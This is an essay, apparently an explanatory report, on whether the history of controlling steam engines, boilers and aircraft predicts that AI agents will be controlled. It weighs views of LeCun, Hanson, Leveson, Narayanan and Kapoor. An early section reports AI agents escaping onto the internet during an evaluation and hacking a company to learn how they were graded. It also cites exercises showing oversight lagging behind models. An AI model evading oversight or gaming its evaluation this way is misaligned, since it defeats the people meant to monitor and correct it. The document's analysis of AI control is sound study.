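# Does the history of controlling engines, aircraft and reactors predict that AI agents will be controlled?

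## The claim that control eventually catches up

Steam engines, aircraft and nuclear reactors were dangerous or hard to control when they were new. Over the following decades, engineers, operators and regulators learned to control each of them, at least well enough for ordinary use. Some researchers and commentators expect that people will learn to control AI agents too. An AI agent is a computer program, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by using software tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

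Whether that expectation is sound affects how urgent research on controlling AI is now. If control reliably follows capability, researchers can leave much of the work until agents are widely used and their faults are visible. Otherwise, waiting could leave people dependent on systems they cannot correct. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to "pace the frontier". *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, an opinion column in The Indian Express, explains the phrase as continuing development, but not so fast that safety research falls behind.

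His call followed a run of incidents. In the most prominent, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how the evaluation graded them (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*). A year earlier, a think tank had run exercises simulating a loss of control at an AI laboratory. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the exercises showed that monitoring and response were well behind what the models could do. None of this refutes the claim, since "eventually" allows for a lag.

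### What control means

Writers on AI often warn of losing control without explaining what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve those goals reliably. The definition excludes the sunrise, which comes whatever people do; winning a lottery honestly, which nobody can do reliably; and travelling faster than light, which is not attainable.

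The reliability required depends on the setting, and Chin and colleagues leave it to whoever sets the goal. A computer engineer might require a piece of equipment to work 95% of the time, but that would be far too low for an airliner. Saying that control "caught up" with a technology therefore means little without a stated standard of reliability.

Control engineers use a narrower definition. In a textbook version that Chin and colleagues quote, the engineer manipulates an input *u* to make some output *y* behave as desired. This takes the goal as given and assumes that somebody can manipulate the input. Chin and colleagues widen the definition because a teacher can control a class, and a party a government, without such an input. They are mainly interested in whether people keep control of what they care about, such as the food supply, even where they do not directly control an AI system.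 The catch-up claim concerns machines, and for a single machine, control means the ability to set a goal for it and reliably get it to meet that goal, which includes stopping or correcting it.

A controller is the person, device or institution that observes a system and acts on it to meet a goal. Engineers call the controlled system the plant. Feedback means using the measured result of one action to choose the next, as when a driver checks the speedometer and eases off the pedal. Chin and colleagues describe this cycle as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. They add that a controller needs enough different responses to meet whatever disturbs the system, and that the parts of a system must not pursue goals that conflict with the purpose of the whole. They count sufficiently goal-directed AI systems among the things that can set goals, so this last condition matters more for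 AI than for a boiler.

Control catch-up means that the gap narrows between what a technology can do and what its operators can reliably make it do or stop it from doing.

### Making a language-model agent

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they train the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. The AI researcher Yann LeCun explains that nobody can predict the exact word, so the network learns to give each possible word a probability (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*).

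Further training shapes how the model responds. Experts write answers for it to imitate. People also rate its outputs, and training adjusts the numbers so that the model favours the kinds of output they rated highly. Where a computer can check the result, as with a program or a mathematical proof, an automatic test can replace the human rater.

Developers then connect the model to tools through a scaffold. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, describes a scaffold as the layer of code, prompts and tooling that lets a model act autonomously. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Nobody specifies the agent's behavior rule by rule at any stage.

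### Who makes the claim, and what they mean by it

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, compared AI to jets when TIME asked him in a 2023 interview, *Yann LeCun*, why he was so sure that AI would not threaten the world. He said it would have been stupid for somebody in 1960 to propose building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people aboard without testing it, and that nobody will build a superintelligent machine that way. Airliners, he said, became very safe through decades of fine tuning. He argued that anybody can imagine a turbojet exploding, but designing a reliable one takes expertise that outsiders cannot follow, so he gives little weight to people who cannot picture how AI could be safe. TIME's editors inserted a note at this point saying that the trial and error behind aviation safety had killed thousands of passengers.

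LeCun's optimism has another support, which owes nothing to history. He wants designers to hard-wire objectives into AI systems so that a system, by construction, cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails. He thinks writing the guardrails will be somewhat like writing laws for people. (People do find loopholes in laws, which is a reason to think that the drafting is harder than he suggests.)

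LeCun has kept this view since. The title slide of LeCun (2024), *Objective-Driven AI*, describes systems that reason and plan yet remain "steerable and safe". According to Digital Watch's session report, *Steering the future of AI*, he again compared AI safety with aeroplane safety. In 2026, having left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, he told Manyika that AI systems may become better than scientists at solving problems and that "we will still be their boss".

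But LeCun is talking about a different kind of AI from today's agents. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that large language models are not the future of AI, and French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) reports that he treats the whole language-model era as a detour. In a Paris talk, which *AMI not AGI?* transcribes in part, he asks for systems that are controllable and safe by design, and contrasts this with fine-tuning, which is how developers make language models safe. Anyone who cites the turbojet to argue that today's agents will be controlled is therefore drawing a conclusion that LeCun does not. His timeline is also much shorter than aviation's. Airliners took decades to become safe, but according to the Digital Watch report, he expects human-level AI within five to ten years. His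 hard-wired guardrails would therefore have to provide much of the safety that aviation gained through time and accidents.

In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), the economist Robin Hanson gives a reason to expect control to keep pace. He considers a future in which software does nearly all jobs and no single system suddenly leaps ahead of the rest. He treats control as an ordinary branch of innovation, in which people devise some methods in the abstract or on small test versions but develop most by watching real systems misbehave. He argues that thinking hard a thousand years ago about how to control a complex firm would have achieved little, and that it was not too late to start once complex firms existed. Hanson therefore expects that as advances in what software can do come faster, advances in controlling it will speed up "roughly as fast". If human efforts fall behind, he expects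 parts of advanced software to have their own interest in controlling other parts, and people can copy what works.

He expects the result to be workable but somewhat wasteful. Large organisations already lose some of their effort to idleness and self-serving behaviour, yet people still get what they want from them. He concedes that late fixes cost more because early design choices become entrenched. But he also assumes that failures mostly do local harm and that such software is several centuries away. He therefore concludes that early control research is no "do-or-die priority", and suggests saving the money or improving general institutions such as law.

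Hanson's claim is about how fast control improves, and improving at the same rate as the technology does not close an existing gap. If control starts at half the level needed and both levels then double, control is still at half the level needed. His case for waiting is also weaker now, because it rested on nobody having real versions to watch, and people now use agents and can watch them fail. Hanson could answer that these agents are not yet the software in his scenario, but his own account of where control methods come from implies that the useful period for finding them has begun.

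The sentence that best fits the optimists' case comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who is not one of them. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, Leveson (2004) observes that inventions have often run ahead of the science behind them, and that the result has been "increased risk and accidents until science and engineering caught up". She lists this among the reasons why existing safety methods are no longer adequate, although read alone it suggests that the period of increased risk ends. She argues that technology now changes faster than engineers create techniques for handling it, and that the time from discovery to product has shrunk from about thirty years to two or three.

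Old methods can also fail on new machines. Duplicating components protects well against mechanical breakdown. But when NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its computer control system, every software problem the testers found came from the part that managed the duplication, while the simpler control software worked perfectly. Leveson concludes that engineers must work harder to prevent the first accident, as well as learning from past ones.

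Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the fullest current version of this claim in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary, they place AI in a line of major technologies that includes electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson (2026), *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*). For control, they point to the familiar tools of monitoring, auditing, circuit breakers and fail-safes. *Artificial Intelligence* (Batabyal, 2026), an economist's account of their argument, draws out the parallel with the Industrial Revolution, after which much human work became supervising machines.

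In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also plainly predict that control will catch up. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that missed two thirds of cases. The tool had learned to rely on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet spotted the illness. They write that methods for catching such errors "will no doubt improve", but admit that "we are not there yet".

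They restated this view several times in 2026, with more conditions attached. In his July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is right "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that build their own improved successors. He compared knowledge workers to crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the lifting. He expects society to have decades to adapt, much as factory owners needed forty years to reorganise their plants around electric power. He thinks control depends on policy, and on people declining to hand over certain things, such as the running of companies, however well the AI behaves.

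His own team's measurements are some evidence against the catch-up claim. Over roughly two years of model releases, agents' accuracy on test tasks rose dramatically, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The team assessed reliability by agents' consistency, their robustness to small changes, their ability to judge their own work and the severity of their failures. Reliability in this sense is only part of control, but on this evidence it was falling further behind capability.

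In May, Kapoor answered Thompson, who accepts the pair's economics but doubts their view of risk. Kapoor acknowledged in the newsletter that slow adoption does not protect anyone from misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to change their habits. He and Narayanan prefer to counter misuse through resilience, meaning defences spread across society, rather than through restrictions on what AI companies may release. In September, they presented their response to the Hugging Face affair as a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities, and they kept the "normal technology" name.

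### The argument in four premises

None of these authors lays the inference out step by step. A fair reconstruction is:

- Record: people brought earlier dangerous technologies under control.
- Process: they did it by a method that others can repeat, namely watching failures, finding causes and changing designs and rules.
- Resemblance: AI agents are like those technologies in the respects that made the method work.
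- Time: the method can do its work on AI agents before failures become too costly to learn from.

Conclusion: people will probably bring AI agents under control too.

All of them accept some form of the record, and Leveson's remark is little more than a statement of it. LeCun and Hanson rely most on process, which for LeCun is testing and refinement by experts and for Hanson is innovation in response to observed behaviour. Hanson also counts firms, governments and legal systems among the things that people have learned to control, so he has a stronger case for resemblance than jets alone would give him. Narayanan and Kapoor rely most on resemblance, as their title indicates, and on the decades they expect adaptation to take. Leveson's own evidence counts against both premises, since the NASA case shows an established method failing on a new kind of machine and her figures for time to market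 show the available time shrinking.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that AI resembles past technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI is continuous with past technologies because its effects arrive gradually, and that this does not follow. The critic is right on this point, because the pace of AI's effects does not show whether methods engineers developed for boilers and wings will control an agent that, unlike a boiler or a wing, can observe its operators and change what it does in response.

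## Steam engines: speed governors and boiler explosions

A steam engine has to turn at a steady speed, and its boiler has to hold pressure without bursting. Engineers had a workable speed governor within about five years, but it took about eighty more before anyone could calculate when it would fail. Boiler explosions killed people for more than a century, and reducing the deaths took inspectors, insurers and legislators as well as engineers. How well steam serves as an example of control catching up therefore depends on which problem is meant.

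### How Watt's governor works

James Watt had a practical engine producing rotary motion by 1783. Mill owners wanted it to run at a steady speed however many machines it drove, so in 1788 Watt adapted the centrifugal governor, which millwrights already used in windmills.

A belt from the engine's main shaft turns an upright spindle, from which two heavy balls hang on hinged arms. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the valve that admits steam to the cylinder, and the engine slows. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens, so this feedback regulates the engine's speed without human intervention.

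The governor has a built-in error. If the mill disconnects half its machines, the engine needs less steam, so the valve must stay further closed than before. The balls hold it there only by riding higher, which requires the engine to turn faster. The speed therefore settles slightly above its old value. Control engineers call this proportional control because the correction is proportional to the error, so some error must remain to keep the valve in its new position.

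The physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in *On Governors*, a paper of 1868, put this into an equation. Let *v* be the actual speed, *V* the intended speed, *M* the inertia of the machine, *P* the driving power, *R* the resistance and *F* the strength of the correction. Then

M dv/dt = P − R − F(v − V)

Once the speed stops changing, the left side is zero, and *v* = *V* + (*P* − *R*)/*F*. If the driving power exceeds the resistance by 10 units and *F* is 5, the engine runs 2 units fast. Raising *F* to 50 cuts the error to 0.2, but no finite *F* removes it. Maxwell thought such devices should be called moderators. In what he called a true governor, a separate moving part keeps increasing the resistance while the speed is too high, and stops moving only when the speed is right. Engineers now call this integral control.

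### Hunting and the mathematics of stability

Both kinds of correction take time to act because the balls are heavy and the engine has momentum. By the time a fast engine has slowed to the right speed, the valve may be too far closed, so the engine drops below that speed and the governor then overshoots the other way. Engineers call this hunting. Each swing is smaller than the last if the correction is gentle and there is enough friction, but a stronger correction can make each swing larger.

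Maxwell described this in a governor that the engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built with adjustable strength. As the regulation became more rapid, the governor eventually went into what Maxwell called "a dancing motion", and the main shaft jerked. According to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, the governor controlled a spinning coil in experiments to determine the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance.

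Maxwell treated a small disturbance as a sum of terms of the form e^(nt), where each *n* is a root of a polynomial that engineers now call the characteristic polynomial. A negative real root gives a disturbance that dies away. A pair of complex roots a ± bi gives an oscillation whose size changes as e^(at), so it shrinks if *a* is negative and grows if *a* is positive. The machine is stable only if every root has a negative real part. For Jenkin's governor the polynomial was a cubic:

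MBn³ + (MY + FB)n² + FYn + FG = 0

Here *B* is the inertia of the moving part, *Y* the drag on it, and *G* the strength with which it brakes the machine. The stability condition comes out as

(F/M + Y/B)(Y/B) > G/B

Strengthening the brake raises *G* and eventually violates the condition, while adding drag restores it. Maxwell recommended hanging a weight in a thick liquid, and noted that ordinary lubricant sometimes provided enough drag already. So a builder who made the moving parts run more freely could make the governor worse.

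A simpler cubic, s³ + 2s² + 3s + k, with *k* as the strength of the correction, shows the effect in numbers:

- At k = 2 it factors into (s + 1)(s² + s + 2). The complex roots have real part −0.5, and the oscillation halves about every 1.4 units of time.
- At k = 6 it factors into (s + 2)(s² + 3), and the oscillation neither grows nor fades.
- At k = 18 it factors into (s + 3)(s² − s + 6). The real part is now +0.5, and the oscillation doubles about every 1.4 units of time.

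The system is stable only for k between 0 and 6. If an engineer saw the engine drifting at k = 2 and increased the correction ninefold, to k = 18, the engine would oscillate more and more widely until some part hit its stop.

Maxwell could not find the full conditions for stability for polynomials above the third degree. When he combined two governors, he got a fifth-degree equation and found two necessary conditions for stability, but could not show that they were sufficient. He noted that somebody had built and used the combined governor. Edward Routh found the general test, which the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Lecture 1* dates to 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz found an equivalent one in 1895. Routh's method builds a table from the coefficients, and the system is stable if every entry in the table's first column has the same sign. For the cubic above, that column is 1, 2, (6 − k)/2 and k,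 which gives the range 0 to 6 without solving for the roots.

Engineers were slow to hear of this work. When Ivan Vyshnegradskii analysed hunting in an ordinary steam engine with a centrifugal governor in 1876, he did not know what Maxwell and Routh had been publishing since 1868, according to a bookseller's note on his paper (The Science Bookstore, *an early and significant paper in the history of information theory*, 2012). By then, England had more than 75,000 governors (Illinois lecture notes). Engineers had controlled speed well enough for business by adjusting, damping and redesigning governors before they learned from the theory why a governor hunted and what to change.

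### Why boilers burst

Watt's engines used low-pressure steam and relied on the vacuum that formed when it condensed. An engine's power rises with the piston's area and the pressure on it, so an engine with higher pressure can be smaller and produce the same power. Technics History's *High-Pressure, Part I* compares two 24-horsepower engines. The high-pressure engine weighed half a ton and had a nine-inch cylinder, while the Watt-style engine weighed four times as much and had a cylinder three times as wide.

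Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam as too dangerous. After his patent expired in 1800, Richard Trevithick in England and Oliver Evans in the United States built high-pressure engines anyway, and by 1802 Evans was running one of about five horsepower in Philadelphia. Evans wrongly believed that doubling the temperature of steam from 210 to 420 degrees Fahrenheit multiplied its force 128 times. He also believed that engineers knew how to build boilers for "perfect safety".

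In September 1803 the boiler of one of Trevithick's engines exploded at Greenwich. The historian Richard Hills, quoted in Yodaiken's *Why programs fail and get hacked* (2005), attributes the explosion to a labourer who stopped the engine without releasing the safety valve after the boy trained to run it had gone off to catch eels. Trevithick complained in a letter that Boulton and Watt had done their utmost to spread a distorted account. The letter appears in Nancy Leveson's essay "High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software", reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021).

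Engineers had two main safety devices. A safety valve lets steam out when the pressure passes a set level. A fusible plug, made of soft metal and set in the boiler wall, melts if the boiler gets too hot, releasing the steam. Leveson writes that explosions kept increasing despite both devices, because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler and had assumed that owners and crews would be careful. Many crews had little training, and they could get more work from the engine by overriding the valve.

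Low water also caused boiler explosions, which a safety valve could not prevent. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, report that steamboats exploded overwhelmingly at or near docks. Crews kept the fires going during stops to save time, but the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat did. As the water level fell, the fire heated and weakened the exposed metal. Steamboat men knew that low water was associated with explosions, but they did not know why.

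### The Franklin Institute and the two Acts

The steamboat *Washington* blew up on its first trip down the Ohio and killed ten people. The only steamboat that Evans's family built exploded soon afterwards and killed eleven. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about sixty. The House of Representatives then ordered an inquiry, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia for experiments. Historians regard this payment as the first federal grant for scientific research.

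Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache tested the theories of the time about why boilers exploded, and blew up boilers in a quarry. The team showed that water in an overheated boiler does not split into hydrogen and oxygen, which ruled out a popular theory that the hydrogen exploded. It found that injecting water into a hot, dry boiler lowered the pressure, whereas many people believed that the water flashed into steam and burst the boiler. It also found that a boiler could explode with no sudden rise in pressure, so a crew watching only for a surge would miss some failures.

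These findings spread slowly. The Institute published its report in its own journal and printed another 500 copies. In 1849, thirteen years after the experiments ended, the Commissioner of Patents included long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

Congress passed its first steamboat safety Act in 1838, after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* estimates that there were more than 300 passengers and 117 survivors, which would mean over 180 deaths. Langlois and colleagues call the Act's inspection scheme "rather toothless", and their statistical analysis finds no effect on explosions.

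The Act that the U.S. Congress passed on 30 August 1852 was far more specific. No passenger steamer could get its papers without an inspection, and inspectors had to examine every boiler once a year. They filled each boiler with cold water and raised the pressure above the working limit, to one and a half times the limit in a high-pressure boiler. Because the water was cold, the test could reveal a weak boiler without scalding anyone. The reference boiler was 42 inches across, with plate a quarter of an inch thick and a limit of 110 pounds per square inch. The stress in the wall of a cylinder is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness. At the working limit, the stress in that plate was 9,240 pounds per square inch, and the test raised it to 13,860.

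Other clauses let inspectors put one safety valve completely out of the crew's reach and required every boiler to have gauges and a water supply that worked "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which addressed the danger while boats were docked. High-pressure boilers also needed fusible metal.

### Deaths and explosions by period

Leveson cites the Commissioner of Patents for the whole United States between 1816 and 1848: 233 steamboat explosions, 2,562 people killed and 2,097 injured. A later estimate by the historian Louis Hunter, which Langlois and colleagues quote, is 3,270 deaths over the same years. For the western rivers, Langlois and colleagues give yearly rates per million person-miles, counting passengers and crew. Multiplying these by their mileage estimates recovers the numbers of explosions and deaths:

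| Years | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per million person-miles | Explosions a year per 10,000 tons of shipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825–29 | 17 | 88 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 1831–38 | 63 | 735 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| 1839–52 | 151 | 1,557 | 0.09 | 1.0 |
| 1853–60 | 47 | 578 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

The table leaves out 1830, the worst year by rate, because the mileage printed for that year is identical to the 1828 figure and is probably a misprint. If the printed mileage is correct, it implies about ten explosions and 117 deaths.

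Langlois and colleagues argue that steamboats were becoming steadily safer long before Congress acted effectively. Explosions per mile fell from the start, but each explosion killed more people, so deaths per mile did not fall between the late 1820s and the 1830s (unless 1830 is counted with the earlier years). The early fall in explosions is also small when measured against tonnage. Travel was safer per mile in 1839–52 than in 1831–38, but average deaths rose from 92 to 111 a year because so many more people were travelling.

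Sources disagree about how many people died in the years around the 1852 Act. In Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, a supporter claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. The encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852* gives over 700 deaths from seven explosions in the eight months before the Act. The series above records only 238 deaths for all of 1852, though it covers only boiler explosions on western rivers. It also records ten deaths in 1853, so the supporter exaggerated the law's success only slightly.

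### Theory, design, inspection, insurance and law

Much of the improvement came from workshops rather than from science. In the years before 1852, steamboat builders widely adopted the "doctor pump", a feed pump that worked while the boat was docked. They also replaced brittle cast iron with wrought iron in boiler ends, and from about 1850 they could buy glass water gauges that steam did not cloud. The doctor pump dealt with low water before most of its users understood why low water was dangerous, just as mill owners used governors for decades before Maxwell published equations describing them.

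Langlois and colleagues suggest that changes in ownership also helped, since an owner with many partners has less reason to train and watch the crew. But ownership can hardly explain the gains of the 1830s, because the proportion of boats with five or more owners rose from 24% in 1830 to 32% in 1840 and fell only later.

The evidence for the 1852 Act is stronger. From 1849–52 to 1853–56, explosions per person-mile fell by about 65% and deaths by about 82%, mostly in the first year. The gradual spread of pumps and gauges through a fleet would not normally cause such a sudden drop. Langlois and colleagues accept that the law had a dramatic initial effect, but suspect that federal research mattered more in the long run. The effects of the law and the research are hard to separate, because inspectors enforced the use of gauges and water supply systems that engineers had devised, and inventors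 took out about thirty patents for steam gauges in the 1850s, after almost none before.

Leveson compares the United States with Britain. Congress did not extend the law to locomotives or factory boilers, and those went on exploding. In Britain, a parliamentary committee recommended frequent boiler inspections in 1817, but the government did nothing. Britain enforced high standards only in the later nineteenth century, and explosions then fell dramatically. In 1905 boiler explosions killed 14 people in Britain and 383 in the United States. The United States had about twice the population, so the risk per head was roughly fourteen times as high. It may also have had more boilers per head, which would account for part of the gap. American and British engineers had access to much the same science, so enforcement probably explains a good deal of the difference.

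Insurers covered boilers whose makers and operators took great care over safety, which gave factory owners a financial reason to meet a standard that no law imposed. Leveson credits safer boilers to insurers, associations for preventing explosions, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose uniform boiler code first appeared in a 1914 edition. She gives no figures to separate their effects.

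### How long control took

The lag in controlling engine speed depends on the standard of control. If a device only has to keep a working engine close to its set speed, the lag was five years, from Watt's rotary engine of 1783 to his governor of 1788. If engineers must also be able to calculate in advance whether a governor will be stable, the lag was 85 years for systems like Jenkin's and 93 years for the general case.

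A reasonable standard for judging whether boiler pressure was under control is the risk that Americans accepted on the railways in 1900, 0.057 passenger deaths per million passenger-miles. On the western rivers, the death rate from steamboat explosions stayed below that level every year from 1853 until the data end in 1860. Counting from 1820, when 69 steamboats were working on those rivers, control took 33 years, much longer than language-model agents have existed.

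That figure is probably too favorable. In June 1858 the *Pennsylvania* exploded near Memphis and burned, and Scientific American's *Mississippi Explosions* reported at least 250 dead. The series has only 98 deaths for all of 1858, and 250 would have put the rate at about 0.09. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, and an article quoted in the forum thread *Steamboat Act of 1838 and 1852* says that it probably killed more people than the *Titanic*, which means about 1,500. At the traffic levels of 1860, that would be more than nine times the standard. Steamboats with safer boilers were also still dangerous for other reasons. Explosions account for only 80 of the 474 deaths in Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860*.

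The lag was even longer for boilers on land. In Britain, annual deaths from boiler explosions had fallen below twenty by 1905, about a century after the first high-pressure engines. In the United States, the first ASME boiler code came 112 years after Evans's Philadelphia engine.

Engine speed took five years to control and boiler explosions took a century, for fairly simple reasons. An owner could see that an engine running at the wrong speed was spoiling his work, adjust it, and try again the same afternoon. Corrosion and low water in a boiler were hard to see from outside, and an explosion destroyed much of the evidence. A steamboat captain who kept the fires up to save time also endangered his passengers as well as himself, and they had no say in it.

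### Leveson's comparison with software

Leveson wrote her essay in the early 1990s to criticize her own field. She thought that methods for writing reliable software lagged behind computer hardware, as boilers had lagged behind the engines they fed. She also thought that programmers were adopting safety measures without knowing enough about the failures they were meant to stop, as engineers had done with the fusible plug.

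Her main example is N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers borrowed the idea from duplicating hardware parts, but it helps with software only if the teams make different mistakes, and several experiments cast doubt on whether they do. Another example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Its designers removed the usual hardware interlocks because they trusted the software to do the same job, and the machine gave patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer eventually added hardware safety devices.

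She did not want to hold computers back the way Watt had tried to hold back high-pressure steam, which he only delayed in Britain. She preferred the example of Elihu Thomson, an electrical engineer who thought high-voltage current too dangerous but designed safety devices for it. For software, she recommended simple designs that people could check, and proper training for those who build them. She warned that badly written rules can do harm, since a standard may require a method that nobody has shown to work.

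The comparison is most convincing about human behavior, since owners override safeguards and then blame the operator, but it is weaker about engineering. A rule relating pressure to plate thickness holds for every cylindrical boiler of the same iron, so each explosion that engineers understood helped them protect other boilers. A new program, however, can fail in a way that no earlier program did. Leveson also thought the stakes were higher with software, because computers were beginning to control systems in which even a few accidents might be disastrous. She called trial and error a very slow way to accumulate knowledge and wanted software engineers to experiment before accidents happened, whereas the boiler experiments were funded in response to explosions.

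## Aircraft and reactors: how much control came before power

With aircraft and reactors, much of the work on control came before the power. The Wright brothers spent three years learning to balance and steer gliders before they fitted an engine, and the physicists who built the first reactor had control rods in place before the chain reaction could sustain itself. The early history of these technologies is therefore not a clear case of control catching up with power. Both later became more than their operators could reliably control, and the evidence that control then caught up is much stronger for aircraft than for reactors.

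### The Wrights' gliders

In *The Early History of the Airplane*, the Wright brothers sort the difficulties of flight into three groups: making wings that lift, making an engine light enough, and balancing and steering the machine in the air. They thought others had largely solved the first two. In 1893 a machine weighing 8,000 pounds lifted itself off the ground, but it crashed because its operators could not balance or steer it.

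The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal steered by shifting his body. He died after a crash in 1896. The Wrights estimated that he had spent about five hours in the air over five years. They admired him but thought his method could not work on larger machines, because a pilot's weight is fixed and he can move it only so far, while the force of a gust grows with the area of the wing and the speed of the wind. They decided to twist the wings instead, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other. With this method, doubling the wing area doubles both the force of the gust and the force available to correct for it.

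Earlier designers had set the wings in a shallow V, which rights an aircraft in calm air but makes it rock in gusts. The Wrights instead built a glider with no tendency to right itself and left the balancing to the pilot. This made the pilot part of the feedback loop, so he needed a lot of practice, which was dangerous enough to have killed Lilienthal.

Their answer was to tether the glider like a kite in a strong wind, so that a pilot could practise for hours close to the ground. According to the published tables of air pressure, the 1900 glider should have flown at an angle of three degrees in a 21-mile-an-hour wind. But with a man aboard in a 25-mile-an-hour wind, the angle was closer to 20 degrees. The brothers instead flew it mostly without a pilot, working the controls by cords from the ground, and got about two minutes of gliding practice that season.

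The 1901 glider had nearly twice the wing area but still produced too little lift. It also turned the wrong way, because the wing at the steeper angle met more air resistance, slowed down and dropped. The brothers had expected the opposite, since that was what they saw when they tested the machine safely as a kite. A fixed fin at the rear made the fault dangerous. After some time, they solved the problem with a movable rudder that worked together with the twisting of the wings.

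The Wright brothers had stopped trusting the published tables of air pressure on wings, so they built their own testing apparatus and measured nearly 50 wing shapes at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5 degrees. The glider they designed from these measurements made almost 1,000 flights in the autumn of 1902, some of them against winds of 36 miles an hour. They built an engine only after these flights.

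The Wrights' control was still incomplete when they added power. On 17 December 1903 the front rudder kept overcorrecting, and the first flight ended after 12 seconds when the machine darted into the ground. In 1904 their machine sometimes rolled over sideways in a turn, whatever the pilot did, and in 1905 it hit a thorn tree. The brothers did not fully cure these faults until the end of September 1905, 21 months after the first powered flight. But in *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*, Harper and Cooper credit much of the success of 1903 to handling that was adequate for the task, which the Wrights then refined as their flights grew longer.

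The Wrights did use trial and error. Wilbur compared flying to riding a difficult horse, and thought that people who got on the horse generally became better riders than people who studied it from a fence. But the brothers made most of their errors at low speed, near the ground, with one person aboard.

### Langley's engine

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, seems to have done the opposite. In 1896 two of his steam-powered models flew steadily for 3,300 and 4,200 feet, and he decided that a larger copy would carry a man. His team then spent about five years on the engine, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly*. It weighed 120 pounds and produced 52 horsepower, compared with 12 for the Wrights' engine. The pilot, Charles Manly, had never flown a glider. The aircraft fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before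 the Wrights flew.

Langley's failure is thin evidence against putting power before control, although people often use it to teach that lesson. His aircraft never stayed up long enough for anybody to find out whether Manly could steer it. On the second attempt the wings snapped. Engineers who examined the design decades later thought it highly probable that the air had twisted the wings until they failed, which is a structural fault. Langley had mistakenly trusted small models without testing anything at full size. If the wings had held, though, Manly would have had to learn to fly during his first flight.

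### Flying qualities, autopilots and fly-by-wire

After 1905, most progress in controlling aircraft came from refining machines that already flew. In 1908 Glenn Curtiss's group began using ailerons, small movable surfaces that roll the aircraft, so builders no longer had to make the whole wing flexible. In June 1914 Lawrence Sperry flew past a panel of judges near Paris with his hands above his head while his mechanic walked out along the lower wing. A gyroscopic device kept the aircraft level by automatically correcting tilt, as Watt's governor had corrected changes in engine speed. The spinning gyroscope kept its direction as the aircraft tilted around it, and the tilt closed an electrical contact that opened a valve. Compressed air then moved the ailerons and the elevator (the surface that raises or lowers the nose) until the aircraft was level again.

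Pilots could say whether an aircraft handled well, but for decades designers had no agreed way to turn that opinion into a specification. NASA's forerunner, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, set out to find one. Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* drew on complete flight tests, finished by 1941, of 16 aircraft of different types. His team measured how each aircraft responded to its controls, compared the results with pilots' opinions, and kept the measurements that mattered.

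One requirement concerns the force a pilot needs to pull the aircraft into a tight turn. If the force is too great, the pilot cannot turn sharply enough, and if it is too small, he may break the wings by accident. Gilruth required a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the greatest load the structure could bear. A fighter built for nine times the force of gravity (9 g) can add 8 g to the 1 g of level flight, so the minimum is 30 ÷ 8, or about 4 pounds per g. Fighter pilots found anything above 6 pounds per g heavy. Designers, who previously had only pilots' remarks that the controls felt wrong, could therefore aim for 4 to 6 pounds per g.

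The tests also removed a requirement about the long, slow wave in which an aircraft left to itself can trade speed for height and back again. Gilruth reports that the character of this motion did not correlate with how well pilots could fly the aircraft, because they had plenty of time to correct it. But he wanted a fast oscillation gone after a single cycle. The time available to the controller mattered more than whether the aircraft was stable.

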